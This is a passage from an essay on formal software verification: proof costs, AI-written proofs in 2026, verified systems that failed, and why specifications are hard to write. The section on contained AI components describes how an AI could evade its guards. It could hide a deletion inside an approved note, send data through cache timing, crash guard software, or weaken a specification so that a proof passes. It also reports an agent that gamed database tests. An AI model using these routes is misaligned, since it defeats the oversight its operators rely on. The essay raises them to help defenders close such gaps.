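Changing the code could require too much new proof for a company that releases a new version every month. When the team added a system call that combined a few existing ones, the design and programming took a day and the proof took less than a week. But adding interrupts and page tables, which affect many parts of a kernel, took several months of programming and between one and a half and two person-years of new proof.

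Verification effort also grew faster than program size. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues in the seL4 group compared the length of formal statements, including the definitions they depend on, with the length of their proofs. Proof length rose roughly with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long needed about four times as much proof. Formalized textbooks had shown a roughly constant ratio. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) proposed coping with larger systems by estimating the effort in advance and by generating code and proof together.

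Automatic solvers reduced the labor but did not remove it. A Dafny user often has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. In a loop that adds up a list, for example, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. The solver can check an invariant easily but often cannot find one, and most programmers have never learned to write them.

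The seL4 figures do not include a separate item for human review of the specification. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that other people did much of this review over the following years, as referees or by building further verified systems on top of seL4 and CompCert, and that they found bugs. A researcher's reputation also depended on not having proved something trivial.

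### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that companies had avoided it because, for most software, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proofs. He thought language models could make proofs the cheaper option, since a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model writes and the model can try again. He also argued that AI-written code needs more checking than people have time for. He expected writing the specification to become the hard part, and he considered the risk of losing meaning in translation between English and formal language to be manageable.

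The evidence at the time was mixed. A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications tested "vericoding", in which a model must write a program from a specification and prove that the program meets it. Models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains most of the difference. The CLEVER benchmark was harder because models also had to write the specification from an English description and prove that it matched a hidden reference version. The best models completed one of its 161 problems from start to finish. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the research company Galois, reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

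We can infer little about current models from these scores. A larger experiment by Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, had very different results. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the translation of a textbook with 1,276 formal statements from Rocq into Lean, including proofs that each translation is faithful. AI models handled 97% of the statements without help. People solved six very difficult ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that verifying the translations by hand would have taken two and a half person-years.

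A correct translation is one that matches the Rocq original, so a program derived the requirement for each of the 1,276 translations from the original, and no person had to decide what "correct" meant for each one. Most of the later successes in verifying software also started from a requirement that somebody had already written down for another purpose.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs fuzz tests on widely used open-source software. Each test needs an entry point, a short program that passes a string of bytes to part of a library, such as the function that reads an image file. The service only records crashes, so the person who writes an entry point does not have to specify the library's correct output.

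Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a collaboration with Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Each theorem has roughly this form:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program, when it runs on *x* in the modeled machine, exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

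The theorem covers every possible input below this limit, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. An assertion is a condition a programmer writes into the code that should hold whenever the program reaches that point. An entry point can use assertions to specify more than the absence of crashes, for instance that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but only if its author thought to include the condition.

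The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V, an openly published processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The formal model describes what each instruction does and how Linux responds to a program's requests, such as those for more memory. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't rely on the compiler being correct. As Keles points out, one model also works for programs in every language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each language, such as C or Rust.

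The drawback is that machine code is much harder to reason about. A C program has named variables and typed data, while its compiled version has only registers and numbered memory cells. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, which is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. If a line of C compiles to about five instructions, which is a rough guess, that is more than 150 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. The seL4 proof also established full functional correctness, not just the absence of crashes.

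The longer proofs were still far cheaper, because the old cost was paying people to write each line. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At this rate, 180 million lines would take one person 18,000 years. People look for clever ways to shorten a proof because every line takes them time, whereas an AI model can work through thousands of similar cases. As with the long AI-written proofs in mathematics, the extra length requires little besides computing time.

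The attempts at proof also exposed bugs. A program that crashes on some input cannot satisfy the theorem, so the proof gets stuck at the step where the crash would happen. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When a program needed fixes, the theorem applies to the repaired code, and users benefit only once its maintainers adopt the repair. Claude could not complete every proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some of the unproved programs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

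### Modeling real machines

Most people run these libraries under conditions different from those the theorems assume. The formal model has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and each program is one self-contained file. Real programs often run several threads, and most load shared libraries when they start. OpenNET lists threads, this dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the proofs leave out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a sentence in which Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged that most users have x86 or ARM processors and the standard library glibc. The study used RISC-V and a smaller library called musl.

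Leip's own project shows how much this difference matters. The security companies Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 to build a Lean model of x86 programs running under Linux. Before a C program's own code starts, glibc runs a long setup that uses about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. One step compares two strings. The musl function for this has 14 instructions and four jumps. On the processor the team modeled, glibc selects a highly optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and the team had to prove how that version behaves before it could prove anything about even a very simple program.

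By the end of October the team had a proof about complete runs of one such program, including input, output and memory use. The proof assumes a specific processor model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's setup, though it limits what the program may do before crashing. These conditions are reasonable for a first result, and it is useful that Leip states them openly, but a headline calling the program "verified" would omit them.

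Multithreaded code can also be verified. Researchers at MIT have proved properties of the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a modeled RISC-V machine with eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures. Modeling more of the real machine makes the guarantee more relevant, but readers then have to trust a larger model.

### Requirements beyond not crashing

Some of the 2026 proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation follows RFC 1950, the 1996 document that defines the zlib compression format. Engineers wrote it so that different programs could read one another's files, and it is precise enough to translate into a formal specification.

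Cryptography has many specifications that code can be checked against. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library that language models wrote entirely in assembly code. It includes every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses, in versions for six types of processor. Lean proofs show that each routine computes what the algorithm's specification requires and that its running time does not reveal secrets. Because the proofs cover correctness, the models could optimize the assembly code aggressively without anyone having to understand it. Project Everest established the same kinds of properties, but it took a group of research institutions years.

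Verifying the messaging app Signal is more ambitious, because its users want security guarantees as well as correctly implemented algorithms. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code of libsignal, the library behind the app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after the keys are stolen, because the two phones keep exchanging new ones. These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

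The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human help. An agent also drafted the specifications, but people guided it and approved the result. A skeptical user has to trust the specifications and the model of the processor, which together come to about 26,000 lines. That is only 0.4% of the size of the proof, but three times the length of seL4's entire C code.

If no precise specification exists, the first task is to write one. Python has a reference manual, but in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In the Anthropic study, Claude wrote a new program in Rust that runs a subset of Python, and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython's behavior. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both the new program and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95%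 of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, are building a formal model of CPython. AI agents translate its functions into Lean line by line and test each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents try to prove things about a translation only after testing it, and a second agent has to approve the work. By November 2026, the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, which covered 16% of CPython. It has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. Modeling one existing program in full is therefore still a large job even when AI agents do the writing, although bug reports like these may justify much of the effort.

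### Which costs fell

Writing proofs has become far cheaper, as Kleppmann predicted. Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had already made formal verification mainstream, and guessed that the amount of software described as formally verified had grown perhaps a thousandfold.

Maintaining proofs probably takes less work now too, since AI agents can redo overnight a proof that would have occupied a team for a year. But maintenance figures comparable to those for seL4 are not yet available for the large results of 2026. Proofs about machine code need to be redone more often than proofs about source code because each applies to one exact file, and a new version of the compiler produces a different file even if the source code is unchanged.

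Models of processors and operating systems still take a lot of work to build and are prone to error, but people can share them. Leip describes the checker and the execution model as work that is done once and used for many programs. Each program has its own requirements, though, and specifying them has become a relatively more important part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because nobody had decided what correct behavior would be. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

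Human review may even have become harder. Readers once had good reason to assume that a "verified" system satisfied some demanding requirement, since nobody would spend 20 person-years on a trivial one. Now that proofs take little effort, the existence of a proof doesn't show that the proved statement is worth anything. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties they have proved. Leip fairly counters that the statements about a program are much shorter than the proofs, so experts can concentrate on a small part of the text, which helps if they know what the statements should contain.

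The Anthropic study avoided most of this problem by choosing a requirement that nearly every program shares. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash or write outside its own memory, whether it reads images or decompresses files, so the same theorem could be reused for all 239 proofs with only the entry point changed. But the theorem doesn't specify what any of the programs should do. A library that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it, provided the entry point contained no further assertions, just as a program that returns an empty list satisfies the order-only specification of sorting. Similarly, an AI system can send a user a false report or pay the wrong person through software that never crashes.

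## Verified systems that failed their purpose

Formally verified systems have failed their users since at least the 1990s. In most cases the theorem still held, and the fault lay in an incomplete requirement, in unverified code next to the verified code, or in a physical effect that the formal model omitted. More proof would have helped in some of these cases but not others, depending on where the fault lay.

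### Requirements that left something out

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, she sends him a fresh random number that only he can decrypt. He returns it with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and she sends his number back. Each has now decrypted something that only the right person could decrypt. About ten years later Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analyzed the protocol in a logic for reasoning about what each party may believe, and derived the conclusions they wanted.

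In 1995 Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, found an attack on the protocol that doesn't require breaking the encryption. Alice chooses to contact a dishonest third user, who relays messages between her and Bob so that Bob believes Alice is talking to him. The earlier analysis assumed that legitimate users are honest, so its theorem didn't apply. Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his name in his reply, which lets Alice notice that the wrong person has answered. He also gave a model checker a description of the protocol that allowed for dishonest users, and it found the attack automatically.

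WPA2, the protocol that secures most Wi-Fi networks, had stronger proofs and failed in a different way. A device and an access point first exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, gave a formal proof that covered this handshake: the key stays secret and both sides know whom they are dealing with, even if an attacker alters or replays messages. The device then encrypts each packet of data using the key and a packet number. Other researchers had proved a theorem about this step, which has roughly the following form:

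if no packet number occurs twice under the same key, then nobody without the key can read or forge the packets.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven discovered that an attacker could make the condition false. If the access point gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time, which reset the packet number to zero. The encryption then repeated itself, and an attacker could often work out the contents. (This could even happen without an attacker, if radio noise drowned out a reply.)

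The attack contradicts neither theorem. The key remained secret, as the first guarantees, and the second applies only when packet numbers don't repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake keeps packet numbers from repeating, because the formal model of the handshake didn't include the step where a device installs the key. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the oversight to experts examining the two components only separately, and to the standard, which had no formal description of the handshake's states and was hard for outside researchers to obtain.

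Nobody had formally verified the landing software of the Airbus A320, but a 1993 accident in Warsaw shows how a system can meet its written requirement and still fail. After touchdown, an airliner slows by raising wing panels called spoilers and reversing its engines' thrust. Either would be disastrous in the air, so the software blocked both until the aircraft was on the ground. "On the ground" meant that both main landing legs carried enough weight or, for the spoilers, that the wheels were turning fast enough.

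The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed fast and with one wing low, on a wet runway. The wheels slid on the water without turning properly, and the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right one. The software waited, as required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The crew's speed and outdated wind information also contributed. The software could have been proved to meet its requirement, but the proof would not have changed the outcome, because the requirement wrongly treated the sensor readings as equivalent to being on the ground.

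### Faults next to the proved code

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert, the verified C compiler, by compiling random programs with several compilers and comparing the outputs, since a compiler that disagrees with the majority is probably wrong. The tests found six bugs that made earlier versions of CompCert silently produce incorrect code. In one, the compiled program got a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1 wrong. All six were in the front end, which processed the source text before the verified stages began. The tests found no wrong-code errors in a development version from early 2011.

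Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of PowerPC processors. The model set no limit on the size of a number inside certain instructions, although the real processor allows only 16 bits. The compiler therefore produced invalid instructions, but the next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

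A CompCert developer, replying to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, recalls that later tests found a milder problem, unhandled cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that any program the compiler produces is correct, so even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

FSCQ, which researchers at MIT published in 2015, is a file system with a proof that it preserves saved data even if the computer crashes at any moment. In 2018 a group at the University of Texas at Austin, led by Vijay Chidambaram, tested it by running short sequences of file operations, simulating a crash after each save and checking which data survived. They found that FSCQ could lose data that a program had explicitly asked it to save. An optimization in the unverified code that connects FSCQ to the operating system caused the bug, which the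 developers fixed.

The most systematic study of such failures is by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several machines and has to make them agree even when machines crash and messages go missing. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found sixteen:

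- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code (with its libraries and runtime) through which the proved part uses the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

None were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the researchers had searched specifically.

Most of the shim bugs came from assumptions the proved code made about its surroundings. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. Its shim layer cleared the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Chapar's proved code assumed a reliable network, but the system used a kind of connection that can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data, and a lost packet could keep an update from ever reaching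 a server.

The researchers demonstrated one of the specification bugs by deliberately disabling a protection in IronFleet, the code that ensures a request takes effect only once even if the network delivers it twice. They changed seven lines to do this, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't cover repeated requests. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and didn't consider protection against repeated requests part of the requirement. They added a comment explaining the limit, which someone building a payment service on IronFleet would probably have wanted to know about earlier.

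One of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program rather than in the part of the tool that reasons about proofs. The build program read only the first message in the verifier's output. If the theorem prover crashed, the crash report came second, so the build program missed it and reported success. It could therefore declare any program correct, including one that asserted a falsehood.

The 2026 tests of lean-zip, the verified compression program, fit the same pattern. They found one fault in Lean's runtime and one in the unverified archive reader. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the experimenter first removed all theorems and documentation so that the testing agent would not give up on code it believed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzing tools in parallel and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modeled on past attacks against zlib. Without knowing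 about the proofs, it concluded that this was among the most memory-safe code it had analyzed. The archive reader crashed because it relied on the size stated in the file, which ordinary unzip programs check.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs in libcrux

The proved part of a system can also contain mistakes, as happened in libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, which involved the order in which processors store bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another allowed a 32-bit message counter to wrap around to zero after about four billion messages, so that the encryption would repeat itself as it had in WPA2.

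Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied for the maintainers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he writes that libcrux is a pre-release with both verified and unverified parts, and that verified libraries need testing and review like any others. He compares it with HACL*, a library from Project Everest that has 135,000 lines of generated code and about 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years of use, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code. He adds that nobody has so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

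Kobeissi's company published a response the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen) describes two errors in specifications and one in a proof. They concern ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number *y* by 3329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor first and then round down:

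correct: (3329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) ÷ 2^*d*, rounded down

libcrux's specification: (3329 × *y* + 1664) ÷ 2^*d*, rounded down

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. Somebody had evidently used it in both operations. When *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the correct result is 0 but the specification gives 832, so no correct program could satisfy the specification. Symbolic Software writes that the correct and specified formulas disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong, because both turn 0 into 0 when *d* = 11.

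The other specification error left out a conversion, so the encryption formula added quantities in two incompatible representations. The faulty proof relied on the claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit into a single bit.

The running code was correct in all three places, so a proof checker should have detected that it didn't match the specification. The checker should also have rejected the claim about 12-bit numbers immediately. It did neither because the project's default settings made it accept these modules without checking them. A status page listed the module with the false claim as fully verified, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever switched on full checking for it.

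Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) also reported a wrong specification of multiplication, which made some axioms about Intel processors false. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), the company had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects by April. The exchange was bitter, and Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic software, but the errors are easy to check by hand. Bhargavan wrote his reply before these errors became public. Cryspen later fixed two faults in its signature code and credited the finder. It also promised, in its security policy for *libcrux 0.0.4*, to issue an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

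Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, such as whether the automated build ran the proofs and how clearly the documentation stated what the proofs covered. That kind of failure takes little effort to prevent, unlike most of the others in this section.

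### Timing and seL4

A proof completed in 2013 shows that, in the verified microkernel seL4, a program in one compartment cannot get information from another except through channels the system's designer has opened. The proof covers information stored in memory and registers but not how long operations take, because the formal model does not include time.

Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. By timing its own operations, a program can tell which parts of the cache another program has used, and so learn something about what it was doing. In 2014 members of the seL4 group measured such leaks on several processors and found that software countermeasures worked only partly, and less well on newer chips. In early 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in how processors execute instructions ahead of time. On affected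 chips, Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory that belonged to the operating system. The seL4 developers needed a workaround too, because the hardware had broken the separation that their proof assumed.

They had always listed timing among the things the proof leaves out, so nobody who read the assumptions was misled. The group has since worked on "time protection", in which the kernel divides the cache among compartments and clears shared processor state when it switches between them. This works only if the processor lets software clear all the relevant state, and many processors do not.

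Libcrux has a similar limit. According to slides by Bhargavan, its automated check rejects Rust code that divides, compares or branches on secret values, but it cannot rule out leaks that the compiler or processor introduces. While verifying their own code, the team came across KyberSlash, a timing weakness in several other implementations of the same algorithm. Those implementations performed a division whose duration depended on a secret.

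### How much the proofs helped

The table lists the nine cases. In the last column, "requirement" covers both the specification and the assumptions on which it rests.

| System | Theorem | Failure | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | Each party reaches the right beliefs about the other | A dishonest user could pose as someone else | Requirement: assumed honest users |
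| WPA2 handshake | The key stays secret and identities are correct | Devices reused packet numbers | Requirement: ignored key installation |
| A320 landing software | None | Spoilers and reverse thrust came too late | Requirement: wrong test for "on the ground" |
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves as the source allows | Silent errors in some compiled programs | Unproved front end; processor model |
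| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | Copies of data stay consistent | Crashes, lost data, wrong answers | Shim layer (11 bugs), tools (3), specifications (2) |
| FSCQ | Saved data survives a crash | Saved data vanished | Unproved connecting code |
| lean-zip | Decompression restores the original | Memory overflow; crash on a false file size | Lean's runtime; unproved archive reader |
| libcrux | Selected modules follow the standards | Decryption failures, repeated encryption | Unproved code (9 faults), specifications and proofs (4) |
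| seL4 | Compartments leak no stored information | Timing reveals what other programs do | Hardware model without time |

No running program in these cases violated a theorem that a checker had checked and whose assumptions held. This follows almost directly from what "proved" means, since a violation would have meant that the checker was faulty, as Lean's kernel was in the Collatz episode. It is more informative to ask how large and how useful the proved parts were.

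CompCert offers the best comparison because Yang and colleagues tested it and its competitors with the same tool. In the middle stage of compilation, where most optimization happens, they found 49 bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers, and none in CompCert. CompCert performs fewer optimizations, so it had fewer chances for bugs, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Optimization bugs usually came from a faulty check of whether a change to the program was safe, and a developer has to get this check right to complete a proof.

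Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for the good record of proved components. An unproved component fails if the programmer makes one mistake. A proved component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has an error that hides it:

P(undetected bug) = P(bug in the code) × P(verification misses it, given the bug).

The second factor can be small if different people write the code and the specification, since they are unlikely to make matching mistakes. It is larger if one person, or one AI model, writes both from the same misunderstanding.

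For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from four mature, unverified distributed systems. All four had protocol bugs, twelve in total. This supports the view that proofs removed a real class of errors from the verified systems, but that class made up only about 2% of the reported bugs. About 70% were in management tools and in code for storing data on single machines, which the three verified prototypes mostly didn't have. Proving the protocols of all four systems correct would have left users with nearly as many bugs, although protocol bugs can be unusually harmful.

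The available bug counts don't establish whether verified software is more reliable than unverified software. The three verified systems had 16 bugs in 108,000 lines, or 0.15 per thousand, while the unverified ones had 555 in 812,000 lines, or 0.68 per thousand, more than four times the rate. But most of the lines in the verified systems are proof, and counting only the code that runs might reverse the result. Also, experts hunted for the 16 bugs in research prototypes, whereas users reported the 555 over a year of heavy use. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the totals for such reasons.

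A list of notable failures is even less suited to estimating a failure rate. That would require knowing how many verified systems exist, how long people have used them and how hard anyone has looked for faults. The nine cases are here because they were instructive. People rarely write about verified software that works for years, and unverified software fails too often for every failure to be written up. How hard people look for faults also varies enormously. For example, libcrux had a determined critic, which most libraries lack.

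Jones (2017) raises a different objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study. He argues that verified software should be compared with software that received the same resources in some other form, such as testing. This was a serious objection in 2017, when proofs still took years of expert work. It has lost some force now that AI models write proofs cheaply, but testing has become cheaper too, and nobody seems to have run the comparison.

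The location of the faults is better evidence than their number. Researchers using different methods found that bugs cluster where proved code meets unproved code. This may partly reflect where they looked, since Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded operating systems and hardware from their search. But HACL* fits the pattern over nine years of real use. Its connecting code makes up little more than 1% of the total but accounts for most of the bugs Bhargavan describes.

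### When the contained component looks for gaps

Most of these systems had to cope with accidents or outside attackers. Different faults matter in a system that contains a capable AI, because the AI may be looking for a way around its limits or may find one while pursuing its task.

A fault's rarity no longer protects against it when an AI system can choose the inputs that trigger it. The Warsaw accident required an unlikely combination of wind, water and a low wing, which occurred by chance. An AI system can produce an unlikely combination on purpose, as the testing agent did when it found the tiny range of sizes that overflowed Lean's memory.

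The shim layer is especially exposed because everything the AI does must pass through it. In another Verdi bug, the shim used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a user's data contained them, so a user could hide a second command inside the data of the first. If an approval system let an AI agent store notes but not delete records, the agent could submit a note with a deletion hidden inside it. The approval system would approve this as a note, and the proved part of the database would then delete the record, as its specification requires.

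Lowe's attack also showed that the analysis of the Needham–Schroeder protocol had failed because it relied on the assumption that legitimate users were honest. A contained AI is a legitimate user, with valid credentials and permission to send messages, so a theorem about what outsiders cannot do is of little help.

Timing leaks also become more serious when the confined program is an AI system. An attacker spying on an ordinary program gets only what that program happens to reveal. An AI system can deliberately vary its cache use to send information to a partner in another compartment, which reads the variations as a code. The seL4 proof rules out sending information this way through stored data, but not through cache timing.

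Missing requirements do more harm when an AI is optimizing a program to meet the stated ones. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. The article contrasts this with lean-zip, which AI agents repeatedly rewrote for speed, keeping a change only if the proof still went through. Lean-zip eventually compressed a 212-megabyte collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust version, and decompression still restored every file. It also used more memory than its rivals, and no theorem limited its memory use. The agents preserved the stated property under heavy pressure, so it matters a great deal whether someone has stated the right one.

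The same pressure applies when an AI system writes both the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to weaken the statement. In an example they cite from the benchmark FaithformBench, an AI model had to formalize a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the statement covers no cases and the false step becomes provable. Nothing suggests that the model intended this, but an AI that wanted approval for bad code could use the same method. It could also look for a build program that reports success when the prover crashes, or for a module that the settings exempt from checking.

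Nine of the eleven shim bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made servers crash or hang. That is bad for a database, but it may be harmless in software that guards an AI, as long as the AI can't act while the guard is down. If the AI can still act then, it has a reason to cause a crash.

Defenders can use the same AI systems to search for gaps before deployment, and many of these gaps can be closed. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, mostly by testing the places where proved and unproved code meet. Proofs also now take little enough work that they can be extended to much of the connecting code. But closing a timing leak may require a different processor. A missing requirement is even harder to address, because tests and proofs can't cover it until someone has thought of it, and the AI may think of it first.

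## Why most systems have no formal specification

Some requirements are missing because nobody has taken the time to write them down, and others because the people who build and use a system have never agreed on what it should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by an engineer who plans verification projects for clients, argues that most software has the second problem. In its thought experiment, aliens will spare humanity only in exchange for a formally verified version of the C compiler GCC. People could deliver one with enough money and mathematicians, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could start, because nobody can formally define what a web browser is.

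### What makes a system easy to specify

The essay lists five features that the most useful formal specifications tend to have:

- Mathematically clean: a fairly small set of mathematical notions is enough to write it.
- Easy to reason about: people can study the specification instead of the system and learn how the system behaves.
- Encapsulated: the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
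- Broadly agreed upon: designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- Stable under change: a new version of the system needs few changes to the specification.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read data in a given format) have these features to an unusual degree. A compiler turns one program into another that should behave the same way, however many optimizations the compiler's developers add. Encryption algorithms are already mathematical functions, and everyone has to follow the same published standard or messages become unreadable. Programs can reach a microkernel only through a short list of system calls. For parsers, computer science has a theory of formal languages, which defines a format as the set of all valid inputs. These are also the systems that people have managed to verify. The essay adds that they are easy to specify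 only with today's methods, which took half a century to develop, so the list could grow.

Most other systems have many descriptions, none of them complete. One client offers a two-slide presentation, another a 7,000-page document in ordinary prose. When the engineer finds that the system contradicts the document, the client often replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When the engineer asks whether some behavior should be allowed, the client has often never thought about it. Informal documents still work well because readers can fill in gaps and ignore mistakes. Writing a full specification requires developers to decide what should happen in every possible case, which they rarely need to do otherwise.

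The seven behaviors that people want from an AI system differ greatly by these criteria. Staying within permissions has a clear boundary, since an operator can list the permitted files and the system either requests a file outside that list or doesn't. Honest reporting lacks one because whether a true statement misleads depends on what the reader already believes.

### The PDF standard

PDF looks like a good candidate for formal specification. It is a file format, so the program to specify is a parser, and an industry body maintains an official standard. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, chose it as the main test case for its SafeDocs program. According to DOT&E's *SafeDocs* (2023), the plan was to work out the syntax PDF files really use, including errors that existing software deliberately tolerates, and then find a simpler, unambiguous subset. Galois worked on this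 for several years with the PDF Association. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* explains that the company created a new language to describe PDF because the usual types of grammar cannot.

The main difficulty came from how people use PDF readers. Someone who receives a file that won't open usually blames the reader, not the program that produced the file. Developers therefore make their readers repair faulty files, and each reader does this slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDF files, the Galois team could identify some as malicious and some as closely following the standard, but for most, they couldn't tell whether the file was good or bad.

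The standard itself was also unclear. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes an ambiguity in the rules for inline images, which are pictures placed directly in the page description. The ambiguity dates from the first PDF specification in 1993 and causes some viewers to show completely different graphics from the same file.

Galois ended the project with a formal specification that it called "non-descriptive" and "non-normative", because it neither matched what existing reader programs do nor settled what they should do. Following the official standard strictly would have made many ordinary documents invalid. Following the existing programs would have meant choosing among ones that behave differently. Either choice would have needed the consent of software companies and their users, which a better proof or language could not have secured.

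The work still had practical results. DARPA reports that the participants filed 117 corrections of ambiguities in the international standard, 88 of which were resolved and approved. They also produced a machine-readable definition of PDF's data objects. According to the PDF Association's *SafeDocs Phase 3*, DARPA then offered $1.3 million in seed funding to reinvent the PDF specification.

### Is proof "merely expensive"?

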